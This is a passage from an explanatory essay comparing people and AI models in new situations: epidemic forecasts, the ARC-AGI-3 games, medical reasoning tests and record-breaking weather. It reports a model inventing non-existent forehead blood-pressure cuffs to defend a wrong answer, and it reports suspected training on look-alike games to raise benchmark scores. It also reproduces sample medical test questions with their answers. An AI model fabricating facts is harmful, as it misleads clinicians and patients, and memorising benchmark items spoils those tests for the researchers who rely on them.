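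One possible reason for the change is that the relationship between cases and deaths was shifting. Vaccination was under way, the Delta variant was spreading, and deaths did not follow the July peak in cases as they had followed earlier peaks. If a model's advantage comes from a stable relationship, that advantage should shrink when the relationship changes.

The last two rows of the table come from an early test of a human in the loop. Participants forecast how many people each infected person would infect, and a model turned their answers into cases and deaths. They could preview the cases that their answer implied, and they did about as well on cases as people who forecast them directly. They couldn't preview the deaths or change the fatality rate that the model assumed, so they couldn't correct errors in the death forecasts. Their score on deaths was about twice as bad as the combined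 models'.

Evidence from other diseases gives little reason to think that people have an advantage over models in new situations. Bosse and colleagues describe earlier work by Farrow and colleagues in which a human crowd beat models on two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than them on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a disease then new to the Americas. Munday and colleagues interviewed 15 Ebola specialists during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019 and 2020. As a group, the specialists forecast about as well as two simple models of how the disease spreads between districts. They knew about local violence and access to villages, which the models left out. But in January 2020 they saw no chance of more than 20 cases in the district of Beni, which then reported 22.

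### Social scientists and simple rules

Experts were worse at forecasting how society would react to the pandemic than at forecasting the pandemic itself. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked 86 teams of scientists to predict 12 measures of American life for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. These included life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation and racial bias. All the teams and 802 members of the public received about three years of past figures.

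The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four of the 12 measures and no better on the other eight. The researchers compared the scientists with three mechanical rules: repeat the historical average, let the last value drift at random as it had in the past, or extend a straight line. The scientists beat all three rules on only one measure, bias about gender and careers.

Beating all three rules is a hard test, because nobody could have known in advance which would do best. The scientists beat the average of the three on three measures. In a second tournament, which began in November 2020 with six more months of data, they beat it on seven. Even then, at least one rule did as well as the scientists or better on eight of the 12 measures.

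About half the teams used no statistical model and relied on theory or intuition. Teams that built their forecasts on past data were more accurate, and simple methods beat complicated ones. Accounting for the course of the pandemic made no significant difference. The scientists knew that an extraordinary event was under way, but they couldn't tell from this how much, or for how long, it would change life satisfaction or racial attitudes. Teams with publications on a subject, or earlier experience of forecasting tournaments, did somewhat better. The teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

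In the first tournament, the teams' errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, although forecasts usually get worse further ahead. This happened because many measures jumped early in the pandemic and then moved back towards their old levels. The teams' average error for the winter of 2020–21 also fell by about a fifth when they forecast it again in October, with data from the first months of the pandemic. Newcomers who started with the same data did just as well, so the improvement came from the data rather than the chance to revise an earlier forecast.

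The British experts clearly did better than the public, while the social scientists mostly did not. This may be partly because people in the British survey relied on their own knowledge, and the experts knew more. In the American tournament, the public saw the same historical figures as the scientists, and training in social science added little beyond that.

### Language models enter epidemic forecasting

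Language models have since begun to help with forecasting, so far by writing the forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called ERA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a search procedure picks out the promising versions. In a test on American hospital admissions for COVID-19 in the 2024–25 season, ERA's average weighted interval score was 26 (lower is better), against 29 for the ensemble of dozens of expert teams' forecasts coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

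That is about 10% better, but Aygün and colleagues ran the test after the season had ended, using data as of May 2025. The expert teams had to forecast each week from whatever hospitals had reported by then. COVID-19 was also no longer unprecedented, since the programs could learn from more than four years of figures. Google Research has since submitted real-time forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and another respiratory virus, RSV, during the 2025–26 season. Early results from real-time forecasting that season suggest that machine-written models can match or beat the CDC's ensembles.

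In this work the language model replaces the people who build models. It doesn't read the news and judge an outbreak, as the crowd in Germany and Poland could, so the results don't show whether it would have taken a coming lockdown into account.

Human judgment can still catch some errors that a forecasting program makes. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), public health experts and a computational model forecast a flu season and predicted the peak in hospital admissions about equally well, but the model gave substantial probability to peaks below 200, which the experts rightly thought implausible. Sudden changes also remain difficult for combined models. The CDC warned in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) that its ensemble, then built from 37 forecasts by 29 groups, had again become less accurate that season when admissions changed quickly.

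## People and AI models in games neither has seen: ARC-AGI-3

The epidemic forecasters faced a single new situation and could only watch it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 video games, each a small new situation in which the player has to experiment. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026. Its designers made every game from scratch and kept 110 of them private so that AI models could not learn them beforehand.

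### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's account of the test, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on the grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what the goal is. In one game, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. The grid changes only when the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

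The 25 public games have six to ten levels each, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in all. The first level of each game is easy and shows how the game responds. Later levels combine the game's rules in harder ways. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and relied on ideas nearly everyone has, such as the idea that objects persist and bump into each other.

They also had a practical test of whether two games were too alike. If one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games probably shared too much. By these standards each game is new, mostly because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement.

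### Scoring by actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, because someone who understands a game needs fewer actions than someone who tries everything. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. ARC Prize scores each completed level as (*h*/*a*)², up to 115%, where *h* is the human baseline number of actions and *a* is the model's. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels have more weight, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

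Suppose a game has six levels and the median human needs ten actions for each. A model finishes the first level in ten actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. Each level's weight is its number, so the score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ≈ 8%.

The model has finished three of the six levels. If it had matched the human median on those three, it would have scored 29%. A very low score can therefore hide some progress, and the rise in AI scores during 2026 probably looks steeper than the underlying improvement.

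In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median of the players who completed it. The foundation had found that one person's lucky early choice could set a standard that hardly anyone else could reach. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. These changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, which is negligible for a good player but was as much as the best AI model scored at the time.

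### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had never seen the games before and had one attempt at each game they played. They had to finish every level to solve a game.

ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people solved it, and dropped or revised the others. About ten people tried each game. "Humans solve 100%" is therefore true by design, and it describes the panel as a whole. In the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed. One game accounts for 54 of the attempts, but counting every game equally raises the average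 only to 45%.

The gap between a person and a panel is easy to reproduce. Suppose every player has a 42% chance of solving any game, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of ten players solve it is

1 − 0.58¹⁰ − 10 × 0.42 × 0.58⁹ ≈ 96%.

A single player would solve ten or eleven of the 25 games on average, and would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of solving all 25. These figures are only illustrative, because real players differ in ability and games differ in difficulty. But they show how a panel can almost always succeed even when its members usually fail on their own.

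Such a panel would be less useful as an advisor than its record suggests. The game shows which players have won, but in most real decisions somebody would have to identify, before knowing the outcome, which two of the ten people were right.

The 42% figure may understate what people can do. Many players seem to have given up early, since unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and the testers let people play for 20 minutes before asking them to finish. Some would probably have persisted if more than $5 had been at stake. But the figure is also higher because ARC Prize excluded people who raced through the games with little effort and had already removed games that nearly everyone failed.

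Commentators have often mistaken the panel's record for that of an individual person. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the published attempts. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. An online critic, momom2, roughly guessed 40% to 80% from the graphs in *ARC-AGI-3*.

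momom2 also compares the launch claim, that humans solve 100% and AI less than 1%, to p-hacking, or choosing an analysis because of the result it gives. The accusation is harsh, but the two numbers do measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that anyone on the panel managed to finish, while the AI figure is a squared measure of efficiency. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed the level. For the last level of a game that only two people finished, it rests on those two.

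### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The best AI score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (rescored in April) | Standard |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
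| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize does not publish the 55 semi-private games but sends them to companies' models for testing. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

The early scores are too low to rank models with much confidence. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at launch with 0.37%, against 0.25% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 moved ahead under the April rules. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced another slight change in conditions, a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. The foundation did not retest six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000.

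These details could not explain the summer's gains. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it at only one reasoning setting, so its score of 30.16% may not have been the highest it could reach. Six weeks later, Astra doubled that score on the Standard harness.

Other companies caught up during the autumn. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either harness, so these scores are not necessarily an advance on Astra's 62.7%.

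Many models released in the same weeks still failed almost completely. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, despite getting 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original test in the series, which uses static puzzles. Someone who relied on ARC-AGI-1 scores to pick an advisor for new situations could have chosen very poorly.

### What the harnesses change

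The choice of harness, the software around a model, mattered about as much here as the choice of model. The dispute began with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026. OpenAI's researchers had wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple puzzle games when it had solved open problems in mathematics.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them, but it had to reconstruct its plan from these before each new move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

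OpenAI made two changes. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games. GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that the public games are easier. On the official harness, it scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private games.

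ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launch, it had researchers build harnesses for three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. Without it, the model scored 0% on both. Such a harness contains its designers' knowledge of the games, which may not apply to a new game.

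On memory, Chollet told OpenAI that he rejected software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write down and keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on both at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none.

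The human players remembered their own thoughts throughout, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people. It is also closer to how a customer would use the model. The Standard harness is useful for comparing different companies' models, since it makes them all manage their notes the same way.

### How Astra played

ARC Prize had expected even a model that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. These figures don't depend on squaring or on the weights of the levels, and the median covers only people who completed the level. The objections to the scoring are therefore much stronger against the launch headline than against Astra's result.

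In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules and the moves still to make. In a game with adjustable coloured bars, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 are colours. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July, including equations for reflections. Such notes suggest that the models had worked out rules rather than found the winning moves by chance, though a note may not include everything that led to a move.

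The model needed less experience of each game than people did, but it cost more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize calculates that human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. People in the study had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so this run is weak evidence of how the model compares with them.

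### How earlier models failed

In spring 2026 the best models had played very differently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

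Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. This is similar to the Einstellung effect in the chess players, except that the players' familiar checkmate did work, while the games the models knew only resembled the new ones.

Winning a level could leave a model with a false belief that hurt it later. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level could be won despite this mistake. On the second level, which required it to push objects into matching shapes, it based its play on the same belief and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game. Of the ten people who tried that game, two also stopped after one level and three finished none.

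The two models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the right one, but kept switching to others. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then moved on to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

OpenAI's later findings cast some doubt on this diagnosis. A model that loses its reasoning after every move would likely keep reopening questions it had already settled. ARC Prize also had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode for the analysis, because the normal tests did not return its reasoning. The replays reliably show what the models did wrong, but some of what looks like indecision may have been forgetting.

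### Practice on similar games

Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising them, but its developer could still train it on thousands of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the earlier tests in the series. When Google's Gemini 3 solved puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning used the test's code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The prompt had not mentioned the code or the name of the test.

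Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about level with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common rules, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8.

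Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. One person's benchmark is weak evidence, but there is reason to suspect the same of Astra, because OpenAI released it more than a year after a preview competition made the format public in summer 2025. However, ARC Prize deliberately gave its private games different rules from the public ones and combined those rules in harder ways, so a model trained only on copies of the public games should have done poorly on the private ones.

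If the models did practise, their scores still show that they can learn a new game of a known kind faster than most people who finish it. But the scores would be weaker evidence about situations of an unknown kind. Goldberg's formulas have the same limit, since they were tested on new patients but not on a new illness. The human players also had some preparation, since many must have played video games before.

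### Fixed rules and a clear goal

After Astra's result, ARC Prize described its games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and it does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can settle what a key does. In an epidemic, a lockdown might work one month and fail the next, and forecasters can't repeat either month to find out why.

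Closed-ended means that each level has a fixed goal, which the game confirms as soon as the player reaches it. Players can restart a level after a mistake, and in some games they can undo a move. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes, contradictory instruments and no second attempt. Astra's record is strong evidence that an AI can explore an unfamiliar system efficiently when exploring is safe, but Astra never risked making an irreversible mistake.

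## Doctors and language models on medical cases where the usual answer is wrong

A wrong conclusion in medicine may harm a patient, whereas a player who reaches one in ARC-AGI-3 can restart the level. Doctors and language models have both learned which diagnoses usually go with which symptoms. Several recent studies test what happens when that knowledge leads to the wrong answer, or when most of the facts are still missing.

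Ordinary exam questions no longer reveal much about the best models. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), four models scored between 92% and 99% on questions from the American medical licensing exam, where the usual answer is normally right.

### Questions designed to mislead

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (mARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to resemble those on a licensing exam. Each is designed to trigger the Einstellung effect, which made chess masters miss a short checkmate when they saw a familiar longer one.

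Some questions combine a familiar warning sign with a fact that makes the usual answer impossible. In one, a patient on blood-thinning drugs is drowsy, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. Other questions present a tempting treatment that the doctor knows too little to justify. Seeking more information is an option in 53 of the 100 questions.

A third method is to describe a patient who has a measurement that would normally call for treatment, but to whom the normal limits don't apply. In one question, a man who has lived his whole life on a space station appears to be asleep, with a slow pulse and low blood pressure. His blood pressure is always lower than most people's. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a drug to raise it, but the right answer was to try to wake him.

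The questions require only basic medical knowledge, so that mistakes would reflect inflexibility rather than ignorance. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate.

Another question with this trap describes a four-year-old boy who arrives with broken legs after a car accident. He was born without a left arm, and a month ago he lost his right arm below the elbow. An experienced nurse has measured his blood pressure on the right arm at 55/30, which is dangerously low. His mouth is dry and he is in distress. The options are to shock his heart into a normal rhythm, recheck his blood pressure on his forehead, put a cast on his broken arm, start maintenance fluids through a vein, or send him home.

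Rechecking is the familiar response because doctors often do it after a surprising measurement, but nobody can measure blood pressure on a forehead. The boy has no broken arm, is too ill to go home, and shows no sign of an abnormal heart rhythm. The remaining option is to give him fluids, which he needs even if the reading is somewhat wrong.

OpenAI's o1 chose the forehead. It argued that the boy had no arm for a cuff and claimed that special forehead cuffs exist for children. No such cuffs exist, and the boy still has his upper right arm, where a cuff would normally go. The question is also imperfect, because a child with such low blood pressure needs fluid much faster than the maintenance rate, so a good doctor might object to all five options.

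### Physicians lead in early 2025

Five physicians took the test online within two hours and averaged 66%. In the February 2025 preprint, the best models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. Kim and colleagues added two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 at 52% and V3 at 50%, when they published the study in a journal that November. The physicians' lead over every model was statistically significant.

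The researchers also measured the models' calibration. They asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated the agreement among a model's answers as its confidence. They then calculated the Brier score, which is the average of

(confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a model is always 90% confident but is right only half the time. Its average penalty is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. If it were 50% confident instead, its penalty would be only 0.25.

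Even the best models were overconfident, and smaller ones were generally worse. The physicians took the test only once, so this method can't show whether they were overconfident too.

Kim and colleagues suggest that models could leave unusual cases to clinicians, but this works only if a model can detect that a case is unusual. When a model gives the same wrong answer 15 times, its answers give no sign that the case is unusual.

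### Models catch up by January 2026

A year later, largely the same team tested newer models on the same questions in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75% and the physicians averaged 66%, but the difference was not statistically significant because the physicians' average came from only five people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning also performed about as well as the physicians. The researchers ran all the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at their highest effort setting.

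At least three of the five physicians missed each of 20 questions. Physicians averaged 36% on these, while the top five models each got 55% to 70% of them right in at least 11 of 15 attempts. Shidara and colleagues conclude that strong models can avoid fixation in the cases where people are most prone to it.

Chance could explain much of this difference. Suppose all 100 questions were equally hard, and each physician had a 66% chance of answering any of them correctly. The chance that at least three of five physicians would miss a given question is

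10 × 0.34³ × 0.66² + 5 × 0.34⁴ × 0.66 + 0.34⁵ ≈ 22%.

Bad luck alone would then put about 22 questions on the list, and the physicians would average 35% on them. The actual list had 20 questions, and the physicians averaged 36%. These questions may therefore not have been especially hard for doctors, and another five doctors would probably have done better on them. In the first study, DeepSeek-R1 was clearly worse than the physicians overall, but it beat them on these 20 questions with 51%, almost the same as its score on the whole test.

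The models had clearly improved. The physicians' results appear to come from the original study, so weaker doctors do not explain why the gap closed. The reversal shows that the weakness of early 2025 was not a permanent limit of language models.

The reason the models improved is less clear. The questions had been on a public website since February 2025, and the preprint included the question about the boy and its answer. GPT-5.1 later answered that question correctly, but the answer may have been in its training data. Shidara and colleagues report no check for this. They attribute the improvement to better reasoning, which is plausible, but in the first study DeepSeek's reasoning model scored only two percentage points higher than its ordinary one.

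The models have caught up with the average physician, but not with a group of physicians. At least three of the five physicians were right on the other 80 questions, so a majority vote among them would have scored at least 80%. Claude's 75% is also an average, taken over 15 attempts, and might have improved with a vote.

### When one piece of evidence changes

mARC has no ordinary version of each question to show that the trap caused the mistake. The chess researchers had such a comparison, because they moved one piece to remove the familiar checkmate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, did something similar with 5,383 pairs of medical cases.

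The test cases came from synthetic patients who had one of 49 common diseases and for whom two diagnoses were almost equally likely. A language model turned each patient's data into a written case, then made a second version in which it replaced the evidence for the right diagnosis with evidence for the other diagnosis and changed nothing else. A pair entered the test only if at least two of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 judged that the second version pointed to the other diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96%.

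In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse and low oxygen, and a relative has had a collapsed lung. In the ordinary version, the patient has also had a collapsed lung, and the right diagnosis is another one. In the changed version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the intended diagnosis is a clot in the lung. Chen and colleagues' baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both versions.

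The table shows how four leading models did. The last column covers only pairs in which the model got the ordinary case right.

| Model | Ordinary case right | Both cases right | Kept the old diagnosis in the changed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 11% | 46% |

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more easily misled because they have stronger expectations. The table gives only weak support for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5, but it often switched to a third diagnosis that was also wrong. When they had gotten the ordinary case right, both models got the changed case right 29% of the time.

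The three models that judged the pairs did badly when they took the test themselves. They seem to be much better at recognising the right diagnosis when someone proposes it than at finding it on their own.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the mistakes into three types, and human experts checked some of the sorting. In "blindness" (about 35% of GPT-5's own mistakes), the model never mentions the decisive evidence. In "underthinking" (about 43%), it mentions the evidence but doesn't work out what it implies. In "overthinking" (about 22%), it invents an explanation that makes the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

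*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, an earlier study of hard cases with stomach and bowel symptoms, found a similar pattern. It attributes almost none of the better models' mistakes to missing knowledge. GPT-4o ignored key clues in 73% of its wrong answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often noticed the clues but misread them.

*MedEinst* can't show whether doctors would do better, because the physicians reviewed the cases but didn't take the test. The evidence meant to settle a case also sometimes doesn't settle it. A past blood clot makes a clot in the lung more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker with a family history of one, so a real doctor would order a scan.

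Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on mARC but fell for 61% of the traps in *MedEinst*, probably because the tests differ. In mARC, the facts that rule out the usual answer are often obvious, such as a missing brain, and many questions let the model ask for more information. In *MedEinst*, the model has to commit to a diagnosis, and the changed evidence may be one line in a long history. A model that does well on mARC could therefore still miss a subtle sign that a patient is unusual.

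### Diagnosis before the facts are in

Both tests give the model all its information at once. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) instead tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases revealed step by step. The models first had to select a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. They then chose tests, made a final diagnosis and planned treatment. They received the information for each new step even if they had failed the previous one.

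Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the study, reports in its announcement *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that every model made the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had the full information, but failed on the early list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues say only that the failure rate was "often" above 80%.

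A model "failed" if it left out any correct condition or included any wrong one. If a question lists ten conditions and a model has an 85% chance of judging each correctly, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. It would fail about 80% of the time while being right about most conditions. In the study's own regression, which seems to give credit for partly correct answers, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on early lists than on final diagnoses. That is a real weakness, but much smaller than the headline suggests.

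The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, while the January mARC study used the highest reasoning effort. The cases were public, so the models may have seen them in training. Rao and colleagues did not give the test to doctors, and they say it was not designed to compare models with people.

Marc Succi, who led the research, told Medical Economics in *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that models "cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can". His study doesn't show this, and Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) claim in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* that a model already surpassed physicians at clinical reasoning. Succi argues more convincingly that the early list of possible diagnoses matters because it determines which tests a doctor orders, and a poor list could delay treatment for a stroke by an hour.

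### A disease new to both sides

The start of a case resembles a new disease more closely than an exam question does, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and guarantees that one of the answers is right. The doctors who saw the first COVID-19 patients had neither advantage. The symptoms resembled those of flu and other kinds of pneumonia, there was no test for the virus, and no textbook described it. A doctor in that position needs to keep several explanations open and notice if none of them fits.

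The 29 cases in Rao and colleagues' study only partly resemble cases of a new disease. In all of them, the right diagnosis was a known disease, and later information pointed to it. With a new disease, the decisive test may not exist for weeks. The study also gave no credit for suspecting that the patient had something nobody had described.

mARC and *MedEinst* likewise use unusual cases of known medicine. Kim and colleagues warn that inflexible models could leave hospitals less prepared for a new pathogen, but they didn't test this. The patient without a brain does have an invented disease, "Nobrain syndrome". However, the question explains the disease fully, so the test-taker only has to reason from the description.

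*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes models that were trained on hospital records with certain diseases removed, then tested on those diseases. But the models were built from general language models such as LLaMA, whose training data probably already covered the missing diseases, and doctors know them too. To compare doctors and models on a disease new to both, researchers would have to invent one with consistent rules and let them discover those rules from one patient after another.

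## AI models, physics-based models and human forecasters in record-breaking weather

New cases arise far more often in weather than in medicine. Places around the world break temperature and wind records all year, and researchers can check every forecast within days. These events are familiar in kind but more extreme than any recorded there before. Weather comparisons also include physics-based models, alongside AI models and human forecasters.

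### Equations and learned patterns

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and starts from an estimate of its present state. It then applies the equations for how air, heat and moisture move, in short time steps, up to the date of the forecast. HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is a leading example. Its equations apply equally to temperatures that have never occurred, although it must approximate anything too small for its grid.

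A learned model is a neural network that contains none of these equations and is trained on several decades of data to predict later weather from earlier weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, says such models find subtle patterns in historical records that a person could not extract alone (Michigan Public, 2025). A trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, while a numerical model needs a supercomputer.

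Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. If the hottest August temperature for a place in those data is 40°C, the model has no example of 41°C there in August. But a January record may be an ordinary April temperature, and heat that is new to one region may be common in another, so the data may still include similar temperatures from other months or places.

### The records of 2018 and 2020

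Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can forecast record-breaking weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each land cell of the ERA5 grid, excluding Antarctica. They counted any value beyond these in the test years as a record. For example, temperatures at one point in inland California in August 2020 exceeded every August temperature there from 1979 to 2017.

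The data for 2020 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells.

The researchers compared HRES with three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, and with operational versions of the first two. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). All three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

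The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts for record days were too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a reading beat the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less. Its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models tended to get the same events wrong, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. Shared errors make one model a weaker check on another.

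### Why even a perfect average misses records

Failure to extrapolate can explain only part of a shortfall that grows with the size of the record, because some of it would appear even in the best possible forecast. These AI models give a single figure and are trained to minimise squared error, so their best figure is the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a normal curve with mean *μ* = 38°C and standard deviation *σ* = 2°C. The ideal single forecast is 38°C. If the record is *r* = 40°C, the average temperature on the days that break it is

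*μ* + *σ* × *φ*(*z*)/(1 − *Φ*(*z*)), where *z* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*.

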